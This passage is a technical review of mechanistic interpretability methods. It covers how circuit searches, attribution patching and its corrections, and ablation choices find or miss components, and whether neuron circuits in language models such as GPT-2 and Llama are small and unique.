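Most searches start from the clean run, so they tend to miss OR gates. Chen and colleagues propose searching in both directions and classifying each edge by which search finds it. An edge is AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. In tests on three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete. The difference was largest for EAP. Faithfulness also improved for EAP but hardly changed for ACDC and Edge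 Pruning.

The edges classified as OR in the task with Mary and John look like real alternatives, because nearly all the edges entering an OR gate came from heads with the same function. Edges entering an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions.

However, the classification depends on the cutoff each search uses to keep an edge. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it will include weak ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of edges. The mix of gates also depends on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges. We therefore cannot tell from these results how common OR gates are in GPT-2.

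Searching in both directions still misses some combinations of gates, because the analysis assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both active, or if C and D are both active. In the clean run, removing any one of the four units leaves the other pair intact. In the corrupted run, restoring any one completes neither pair. All four units therefore have no effect in either direction when tested one at a time. ACDC would still find one of the pairs if it started from the clean run, because it leaves discarded units corrupted while it tests the rest.

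### False negatives of gradient attribution

Removing one unit from an OR gate really has no effect, but gradient methods can also give a low score to a component whose removal does change the output. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of this error.

Saturated attention is one case where the gradient underestimates the effect of a change. An attention head distributes its attention with a function that flattens out when one token receives nearly all of it. If we vary how well a single token matches the head's query, the attention it receives is σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score relative to the others. Suppose s is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Attention falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at the clean score is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

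The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

The improved method, AtP\*, has a correction for each problem. For attention, it calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, a procedure called GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

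In the example above, suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. The result is (2 + 0 + 10 × 0.02) / 11 = 0.2, which equals the true effect. The two usually won't match exactly, but a component with strong opposing effects will no longer rank near the bottom.

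Kramár and colleagues tested the corrections on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On a prompt about cities and countries, the attention correction removed most of the false negatives among attention components, and GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons the original method missed most badly. False negatives were only a small minority of the important components. Cancellation mattered less when they averaged over many prompts, because it tends to depend on the prompt.

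Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with second derivatives. If patching changes an activation by δ, then

true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. Attribution patching keeps only g · δ. The second term depends on how the whole later network responds to the change, not just on the shape of the neuron's own activation function. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of the activation function, the error was over 750 per cent, worse than with no correction.

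In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 ranked 7th by its true effect in the task with Mary and John but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th. For the five most important heads, the average error fell from 18 per cent of the range of true effects to 12 per cent with one correction, and to 3 per cent when the change was split into five steps. In Pythia-410M, where patching changed the activations much more, a single correction raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, while five steps reduced it to 18 per cent.

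Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only components whose second term is large relative to the first. But calculating that ratio requires the second term, so this saves little computation unless the correction takes several steps.

All of these corrections try to estimate the effect of removing one component from the intact model. Even a perfect estimate would be zero for both units of an OR gate. Zhang and Wang leave out the terms δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which are the second-order part of the interaction between two components. Calculating these terms for n components would take on the order of n² extra computations.

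EAP-IG, a version of EAP, averages gradients along a path from the corrupted to the clean activations, which can help with OR gates. If both heads in the toy OR gate change together, x moves from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each head scores 0.5. If only one head changes while the other stays intact, x moves from 1 to 2, where the function is flat, so the score is 0 again.

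### The replacement value changes the ranking

Even an exact measurement of each component's effect depends on the value that replaces its activation. Consider two invented components that each add their activation directly to the output, and let the effect be the average absolute change in that output:

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 on 90% of inputs, 10 on the rest | 4 on half of inputs, 7 on the rest |
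| Effect of zero ablation | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Effect of mean ablation | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Effect of resample ablation | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Effect with the best constant | 1.0 | 1.5 |

B matters more with zero ablation, but A matters more with mean or resample ablation. Much of B's output is the same on every input, and zero ablation removes this constant part while mean ablation preserves it. A's mean is 1, which A never produces, so mean ablation causes a small error on most inputs.

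The last row is an example of optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024. It replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, so that the measured effect reflects the loss of information about the input and not the harm done by an unsuitable value. By definition, this effect cannot be larger than the effect of substituting zero or the mean on the same data. But researchers have to find the best constant for each component. Optimal ablation also does not reveal duplicates, because, in the toy OR gate, one intact head keeps the output at 1 whatever non-negative value replaces the other.

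Gong and colleagues measured how much the replacement value matters for finding the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small. They ranked all 141 heads other than the three name movers by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampled values, 0.70 with random noise of a similar size and 0.75 with means. All three alternatives to zero ablation improved the ranking, but many backups still ranked below heads that are not backups.

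### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' own method, conditional co-ablation, first removes a set of components that the researcher already knows and then tests which others have become more important. They justify it with the proof mentioned earlier, that a dormant backup can look just like an irrelevant unit in the intact model. In simplified form, the proof uses a network whose output is

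q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is absent, and b is the activation of a backup. Another unit, n, does not appear in the formula at all. Both b and n have an activation of 1:

| | Backup b | Irrelevant unit n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient in the intact model | 1 − q = 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removal in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removal once the main component is gone | 1 | 0 |

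Only the last row distinguishes the two units.

The score for a component u, given a set S of known components, is

growth(u) = E(removing u after S is gone) − E(removing u from the intact model)

Here E measures how much the removal changes the model's logits across the whole vocabulary. It is the variance of the changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. An equal shift in all logits counts as zero because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Subtracting the second term prevents heads that were already important from ranking high.

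The compute required grows in proportion to the number of candidates. For 141 heads, the method needs 283 forward passes in addition to the run of the intact model, but it doesn't need gradients. Scoring every head with 48 prompts on a single GPU took about 6 seconds in GPT-2 small and 6 minutes in Llama-3.1-8B.

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and compared several ways to find the eight backups, using zero ablation for their own method:

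| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG in the intact model | 0.581 |
| Single removal in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching in the intact model | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Increase in attribution with GradDrop | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states of the model, since the increase in a gradient score works almost as well as the increase in the measured effect. The result also depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed each of sixteen other sets of three heads, chosen for similar depth and similar damage when removed, the AUC averaged only 0.40. The rescaling in LayerNorm is not responsible for the result, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when they held it fixed.

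Even with an AUC of 0.941, the top of the list contains many errors. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six were among the top twenty. Some of the other high-scoring heads may be undocumented backups.

The intact model also contains more information about backups than the table suggests. Without removing anything, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, and obtained an AUC of 0.93. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores that consider each component separately. However, removing the name movers and the eight heads this ranking selected matched the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did.

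Outside this circuit, the evidence for the method is weaker. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the scores and the amount of repair each head did was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, along with ten more heads chosen by each method. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random ones in every model, averaging 6.7 times as much. The average for attribution with GradDrop in the intact model was 6.9 times, so the large advantage over attribution in GPT-2 small did not appear in this test.

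The method also needs a known set of components to start from. This set can be incomplete, since supplying only one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94. Including wrong components does more harm than leaving out correct ones. Adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.74. Finding the starting set is a separate problem, and it is hardest under overdetermination, where no component stands out.

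In a simple OR gate, ACDC keeps one of the two units, and researchers could find the other by removing that unit and testing again. With three interchangeable units, removing one leaves two that can still compensate for each other, so testing either alone would show no effect. Researchers would then have to remove the unit they found, search again, and repeat until the behaviour disappears.

### A search that found no compact backup

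In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) removed a circuit, searched again, and found no compact backup. They studied whether a model expects a person or a thing to come next. After "The victim was examined by the", a person is more likely, while after "The victim was blinded by the", it could well be a thing. They measured this as the average logit of 401 to 450 nouns for people, depending on the model, minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

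Punzo and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Reaching this level took only 1.7 per cent of the edges in Qwen and 7 to 13 per cent in the other models. They then removed each circuit and repeated the search on the remaining edges. The best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.0005 in every model. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best new circuit had a faithfulness between 0.016 and 0.056.

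Removing those 20 edges had reduced the faithfulness of the whole remaining network to 0.056 or less, so the second search had little left to find. These edges were unusually important, since removing any of the other sets of 20 tested left a faithfulness of at least 0.58. Edges that each matter this much behave more like parts of an AND gate than like alternatives in an OR gate.

Punzo and colleagues caution that a larger, more widely distributed backup could still exist. Alternatively, the backups may have been part of the circuit, which can contain up to 13 per cent of a model's edges, and been removed with it. The replacement values also came from the prompt with the opposite expectation, so a backup would have had to outweigh evidence for the wrong answer.

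Where the researchers cut the network may matter most. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer had one of the highest scores, and information about the verb probably passes through it. If so, cutting it keeps that information from reaching every later component, including any backup. The name movers are close to the output, so when they are removed, the backup heads can still read the names from earlier layers. To make the two tests comparable, researchers could remove only the late MLP layers that contribute most directly to the choice between people and things, leave the earlier connections intact, and search again.

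## How small and how unique the discovered circuits are

Circuit searches miss components, but the circuits they find can reproduce a behaviour with a tiny fraction of a model's neurons. Researchers draw three different conclusions from such results. The first is that the neurons are sufficient for the behaviour, which faithfulness tests by ablating everything else. The second is that they are necessary for it, which completeness tests by ablating the neurons themselves. The third, a stronger claim, is that they are the mechanism, meaning that the intact model produces the behaviour with these neurons and not in some other way. Neither faithfulness nor completeness tests this third claim directly.

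### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

The best evidence that few neurons can be enough comes from Arora and colleagues, who studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model, matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They used four kinds of prompt, from "The parents" to phrases with a second noun before the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". They paired each prompt with one that needed the opposite verb form. For each kind, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs, kept the highest-ranked ones, mean-ablated the rest and measured the margin on 40 new pairs. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness and completeness were both nearly perfect.

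The same neuron at two tokens counts as two separate units. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons, so a five-token prompt has about 2.3 million units. The circuit contains about one in 11,500 of them. It contains even fewer different neurons, because the same neuron can appear at several tokens. In a larger circuit for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", for example, neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars".

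The 200 neurons rely on the rest of the network to produce the verb. The test ablates only MLP neurons, so all the attention heads keep working. Mean ablation also preserves whatever a neuron contributes equally to every prompt, so the circuit is best understood as the neurons that carry the difference between singular and plural.

The circuit also has far more connections than neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent.

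The results support the claim that the 200 neurons are sufficient and necessary as a set, but they do not show that each neuron is necessary. A set of 200 neurons that each supplied 0.5 per cent of the margin would get the same scores. The completeness score shows that, with the circuit ablated, the millions of remaining units produce almost none of the margin that neurons normally supply. A second circuit made entirely of other neurons is therefore unlikely, unless something outside both circuits suppresses it. Circuits that share some of the 200 neurons remain possible.

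### How RelP ranks the neurons

Ablating 2.3 million units one at a time would take too long, so Arora and colleagues ranked them with RelP, the attribution method also used in the Pythia study of agreement. Ordinary gradients can be misleading where the network is strongly curved. RelP avoids some of this by treating parts of the computation as constants:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the number by which each normalisation step divides, and the factor σ(z) in each neuron's nonlinearity, SiLU(z) = z × σ(z).
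2. Hold all of these fixed during the backward pass. The model's output on the prompt stays the same, but its gradients are now those of a simpler network.
3. Halve the gradient wherever the network multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activation a on the prompt and its activation a′ on the partner:

score = (a − a′) × ∂(margin)/∂a

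The halving in step 3 prevents double counting. Suppose a neuron multiplies 3 by SiLU(2). Since σ(2) is about 0.88, its activation is 3 × 2 × 0.88 = 5.28. With 0.88 held fixed, raising the neuron's input by 1 per cent raises both the 3 and the 2 by 1 per cent, so the activation rises by about 2 per cent. Without the halving, multiplying input by gradient would give the inputs a total credit of 10.56, twice the activation. Halving the gradient reduces this to 5.28.

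In these tests, RelP found smaller circuits of neurons than integrated gradients (the averaging that EAP-IG also uses) for the same faithfulness. It did so with one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the ranking leaves out any effect a neuron has on where later heads attend. But the final test uses the original model, so a poor ranking would show up as a larger circuit or a lower score.

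### Why neurons give smaller circuits than MLP outputs

Earlier studies found that circuits made of what they called neurons were much larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues point out that those studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are computed after the last matrix has mixed the neurons together. In their comparison, circuits of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

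The write weights help explain the difference. A Llama 3.1 8B neuron adds to a vector of 4,096 numbers, and its write weights usually spread its contribution over many of them. Keeping one coordinate of the output therefore preserves only a small part of the contribution from each neuron in the layer, while keeping a neuron preserves its whole contribution.

Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons are a good unit because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which encourages training to give individual neurons distinct roles. No comparable operation acts on each coordinate of the output. Their attribution scores fit this explanation. Neurons' scores vary more and include more extreme values than those of output coordinates, so it takes fewer neurons to reach the same total.

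Neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits when found with integrated gradients, but about the same size when found with RelP. Neurons also did about as well as SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. Researchers therefore don't need an SAE to find a small circuit for agreement, and using neurons avoids the reconstruction error that an SAE adds.

### One behaviour compared with all predictions

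Preserving everything a model predicts takes far more neurons than preserving one margin. In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured the share of its neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent. Among 23 open models, the share generally fell with size. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

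The 21.5 per cent share is over 2,000 times the share in the agreement circuit, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The loss depends on the probabilities of all possible next words, whereas the margin compares only two verb forms. The forum post's method also keeps the most active neurons and sets the rest to zero, which removes constant contributions that mean ablation would preserve. Choosing neurons by activation is less selective than choosing them by their estimated effect on the answer.

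Agreement may be unusually easy to trace to a few neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. The number of neurons in a circuit also depends on how long the model has trained. In Pythia, for example, agreement circuits shrink during training.

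### The Lion King demonstration

In October 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata. It includes an example in which 18 neurons seemed to determine a single answer. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern language models have one main function.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Goodfire removed neurons from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and tested it on a riddle about *The Lion King*. Solving the riddle takes two steps, identifying the main character as Simba and then naming Scar as the lion who killed Simba's father. The intact model answered "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24 and the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability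 at 0.91.

This shows that the group affects the answer. As Yavuz notes, the essay does not report how Goodfire chose the size of the group, how it removed the neurons or what happens with smaller subsets. Four of the neurons might have been enough, or another four might have had the same effect.

Yavuz investigated this in smaller models by testing every subset of a group of 12 neurons, a total of 2¹² = 4,096 subsets including the empty one. To choose the group for each question, Yavuz ranked neurons by attribution, measured the strongest candidates one at a time, and took the six with the largest measured effects plus the next six by estimated effect. The interventions changed activations only at the last token of the prompt.

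### Twelve neurons that matter but do not carry the answer

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero and then tried other replacement values:

| Intervention | Drop in margin |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | 27% |
| Give them their values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
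| Give them their values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Give them their mean over other capital questions | 0% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | 0% |

The activations of the selected neurons are nearly the same for every question. Their typical size is 2.53, and their typical difference from their average on the other questions is only 0.12. Setting them to zero removes a constant that the model relies on, but replacing them with their values from another question changes almost nothing, so they cannot be what makes the model choose Paris over Stockholm.

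Without the test that substituted values from other questions, the group would have looked like a convincing circuit. It had a far larger effect than random neurons, and the effects of its members added up almost perfectly. The effect also carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones, where setting the same neurons to zero lowered the margin by 24 per cent. But a constant that the model needs for all such questions would produce the same results.

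The neurons contribute to the margin, but about three quarters of it remains without them, and they are not the mechanism that determines the answer.

### How many neurons turn Scar into Simba

For the second experiment, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions like the riddle and tested them on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For example, the question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands has "France" as its intermediate answer and "Paris" as its final one. The models answered nearly all the single steps correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions in their first phrasing. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly with a logit for the final answer at least 1 higher than for the intermediate one.

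Yavuz patched neurons with their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") instead of removing them. The answer counts as flipped if the intermediate answer's logit becomes higher than the final answer's.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
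| Generated text begins with the intermediate answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flip each question | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

No question needed all 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that scaling the activation of one neuron in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 questions about state capitals.

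Unlike the neurons in the capital-city experiment, these 12 are specific to their question. Patching them had nearly the same pattern of effects on rephrased versions of the question. But patching them lowered the margin on other two-step questions by a median of 9 to 18 per cent, depending on the model, compared with 152 to 189 per cent on the original.

When Yavuz patched the neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by a median of 85 to 92 per cent, nearly enough to flip the answer. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying the intermediate one, so a flip does not show that the neurons simply store the name "Simba".

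### Why separate subsets can flip the same answer

Two subsets with no neuron in common may sound like two copies of a mechanism, but ordinary addition can produce them too. Suppose that patching each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5:

- If the margin is 2, any five neurons lower it by 2.5 and flip the answer. Twelve neurons contain two separate groups of five.
- If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons. Any two groups of nine must share at least six.

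The neurons are the same in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs. Yavuz's data fit this pattern. Among the flipped questions with a margin below 4, 13 of 15 had separate subsets that each flipped the answer, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

Simple addition probably doesn't explain every case. If all the neurons push in the same direction and their effects add exactly, two separate subsets can both flip the answer only when the full group lowers the margin by more than twice its original size. The median drop was 1.5 to 1.9 times the margin. The effects also showed diminishing returns, since subsets lowered the margin by only about 80 per cent of the sum of their neurons' separate effects. Two small subsets can then each flip the answer even if the full group lowers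 the margin by less than twice its original size.

Changing either subset is enough to lose the right answer, so the original answer depended on both. The two subsets are therefore not duplicates, unlike the units in the maximum of A and B. The patch also inserts evidence for the wrong answer, so a more neutral replacement might not have flipped the answer.

The experiment shows that patching a few neurons, rather than the full group, is enough to change an answer. It does not show that those neurons could produce the right answer with everything else ablated, so its result cannot be compared directly with the faithfulness of the agreement circuit.

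The samples are also small. By a standard calculation, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with an underlying rate of about 11 to 60 per cent, and 7 in 10 with 40 to 89 per cent, so the difference between Qwen and Llama could be due to chance. The search covered only 12 preselected neurons per question, and neurons outside that group might provide more alternatives. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their margins and did not check what text they led the model to generate. Yavuz did check the generated text for four subsets on the Lion King question in Qwen, and each produced "Simba", but all four contained the same two neurons.

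### Listing every explanation of a small network

A circuit in a large model may look unique only because it is the first one a search found. According to Yavuz, Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by using small networks trained on toy tasks, where they could list every candidate explanation. They generally found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways.

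Even a circuit with a single hidden unit can have two interpretations. Suppose a network must output 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on, and its hidden unit holds 0, 1 or 2 according to how many are on. We can say that the network counts the inputs that are on and checks whether the count is 1. We can also say that it computes "A or B" (the unit is at least 1) and "A and B" (the unit is 2), and outputs 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Both descriptions fit the unit's activation on every input, so we cannot tell which is right by ablating that unit.

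These results show that an exhaustive search can find several faithful circuits for the same task. They do not show how often language models have more than one.

### Different circuits for the same task in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their circuits consist of edges, and they tested each circuit with every other edge set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for each edge the first circuit had already used. On the task with Mary and John, this produced two circuits:

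| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with only the circuit intact | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with only the circuit removed | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here is how often the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Both circuits seem sufficient and necessary, but they share only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges in either. For each of eight other tasks, the two circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

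Chen and colleagues conclude that a task does not have one privileged circuit. They describe the overlap as close to chance, but the two circuits above share about twice as many edges as chance would give. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges in this scheme, so two random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges would share about 46 (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500).

The 96 shared edges may also be the important ones. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Either circuit B cannot work without the edges it shares with A, or the remaining edges outside B interfere with it.

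Repeated searches support the same conclusion. In 20 searches on this task, the circuits had an average of about 930 edges, and 11 edges appeared in all 20. This is far more overlap than we would expect by chance, since even three random sets of 930 edges would share fewer than one edge on average, though Chen and colleagues stress how small the overlap is. With everything else set to zero, those 11 edges still gave the right answer over 90 per cent of the time.

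### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then searched within the 11 edges and found three that reach 86.7 per cent accuracy by themselves. They form a path from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to attention head L10H7, and from that head to the output. When the researchers removed these edges from the rest of the intact model, they got the following results:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
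|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8 to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3 to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing one edge at a time from the intact model and measuring accuracy would have missed all three edges. If they mattered only as links in a single path, removing any one would have had the full effect, so they must also carry signals that belong to other routes through the network.

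The path is surprising because L10H7, the copy-suppression head, works against the right answer in the intact model. In the three-edge circuit, the head probably suppresses each name in proportion to how often it has occurred. The circuit supplies the content that the head copies from each token but not the information it uses to decide where to attend, so the head should attend equally to every token so far. "John" has occurred twice and "Mary" once, so the head suppresses "John" more, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score.

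If that is right, the three edges are sufficient for the task, but the model does not normally perform it that way. Setting everything else to zero changes what the head does. The same concern applies to the larger circuits, because working in isolation does not show that the intact model uses each one as a separate route. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backups because they are already active in normal runs, but activity alone does not show that the model uses them separately.

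They also tested whether the three edges are indispensable. When they barred a search from using them, it found no circuit with over 80 per cent accuracy on the full task. The search succeeded when they split the task by the order of the names, but the split makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other, so a circuit can answer by position without detecting which name occurs twice.

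### How the definition of the behaviour affects uniqueness

Accuracy is a lenient test of a circuit. Suppose ten edges each add 0.3 to the margin and nothing else contributes. Any one of them puts the right answer ahead, so by accuracy there are ten separate circuits of one edge each. Only the full set of ten reproduces the margin of 3. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the contributions of edges roughly add, a large network will contain many different subsets whose totals are nearly the same. But in a plain sum like this one, the intact model uses all the edges at once.

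A stricter definition of the behaviour does make circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on the task with Mary and John from several random starting points, once rewarding only the right answer and once rewarding a match with the full model's probabilities for every word:

| Objective | Average number of edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Lowest overlap between two circuits |
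|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 320 | 35 | 644 | 6% |
| All output probabilities | 499 | 226 | 787 | 34% |

Part of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from requiring only that a circuit give the right answer. The rest may come from the search methods as well as the network. ACDC produced different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it tested the attention heads within a layer. Its circuits had 353 edges on average, of which 174 appeared in every run. EAP has no random element, but its circuits changed when the researchers changed the names in the prompts, and larger circuits overlapped less.

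## Methods that test or train for the components that matter

A search that removes everything outside a circuit can return several different circuits for one behaviour, and some of them work in ways that the intact model does not. One response is to train networks with little room for duplicate components, so that circuits are easier to identify afterwards. Another is to keep the network unchanged and use a stricter test, in which the behaviour must remain when any combination of the supposedly unimportant components is removed, not just when all of them are.

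### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream. In these models it connects to only a few, which discourages training from spreading a concept over many neurons. The procedure adds two steps to ordinary training:

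1. Update all the weights as usual.
2. In each weight matrix, set all but the largest weights to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough.
3. Lower the number of surviving weights gradually, usually over the first half of training.

In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues trained the models, most of which have eight layers, to predict Python code. To test them, they wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one task, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark.

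They then pruned the models to find a circuit for each task. A node in these circuits is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a single coordinate that a layer reads or writes. Pruning learns a number for each node. If the number is positive, the node stays, and otherwise its mean activation over the training text replaces it. The numbers are chosen to minimise

task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

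where k sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Gao and colleagues compared the smallest circuits that reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Removing the circuits from otherwise intact models severely damaged performance on the tasks.

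Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match frontier models. To partly work around this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change across, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of mark.

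Sparse training also leaves some redundancy. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, two successive attention layers write nearly the same signal to one coordinate of the residual stream. Setting the later layer's contribution to zero raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 nats per token. Replacing it with a linear function of the earlier layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007, which suggests that the later layer mostly adds more of the same signal.

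The bracket circuit is also the best evidence that pruning can find what a model does. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the earlier tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The unpruned model made these mistakes on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

### Circuits for behaviours the model does not have

In February 2026 Drori replicated the work on models trained on simple stories, using three tasks. The models had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people named in a sentence, and decide whether a sentence ended in a question mark or a full stop. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, though on the third task only two of them did, and by a smaller factor. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found several signs that they did not match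 the models' computations.

Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task. In sentences where the model should predict "he" or "she", Drori changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The difference in size is mildly reassuring, but if pruning can build a circuit for a behaviour that the model lacks, a low task loss is weak evidence that the model uses the circuit.

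Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. In the "he" or "she" task, one attention head in the full model attends from the last token to the name. In one pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and it worked only because the signals it copied were almost zero everywhere except on names. The copy-suppression head in the three-edge GPT-2 circuit probably changed roles in a similar way.

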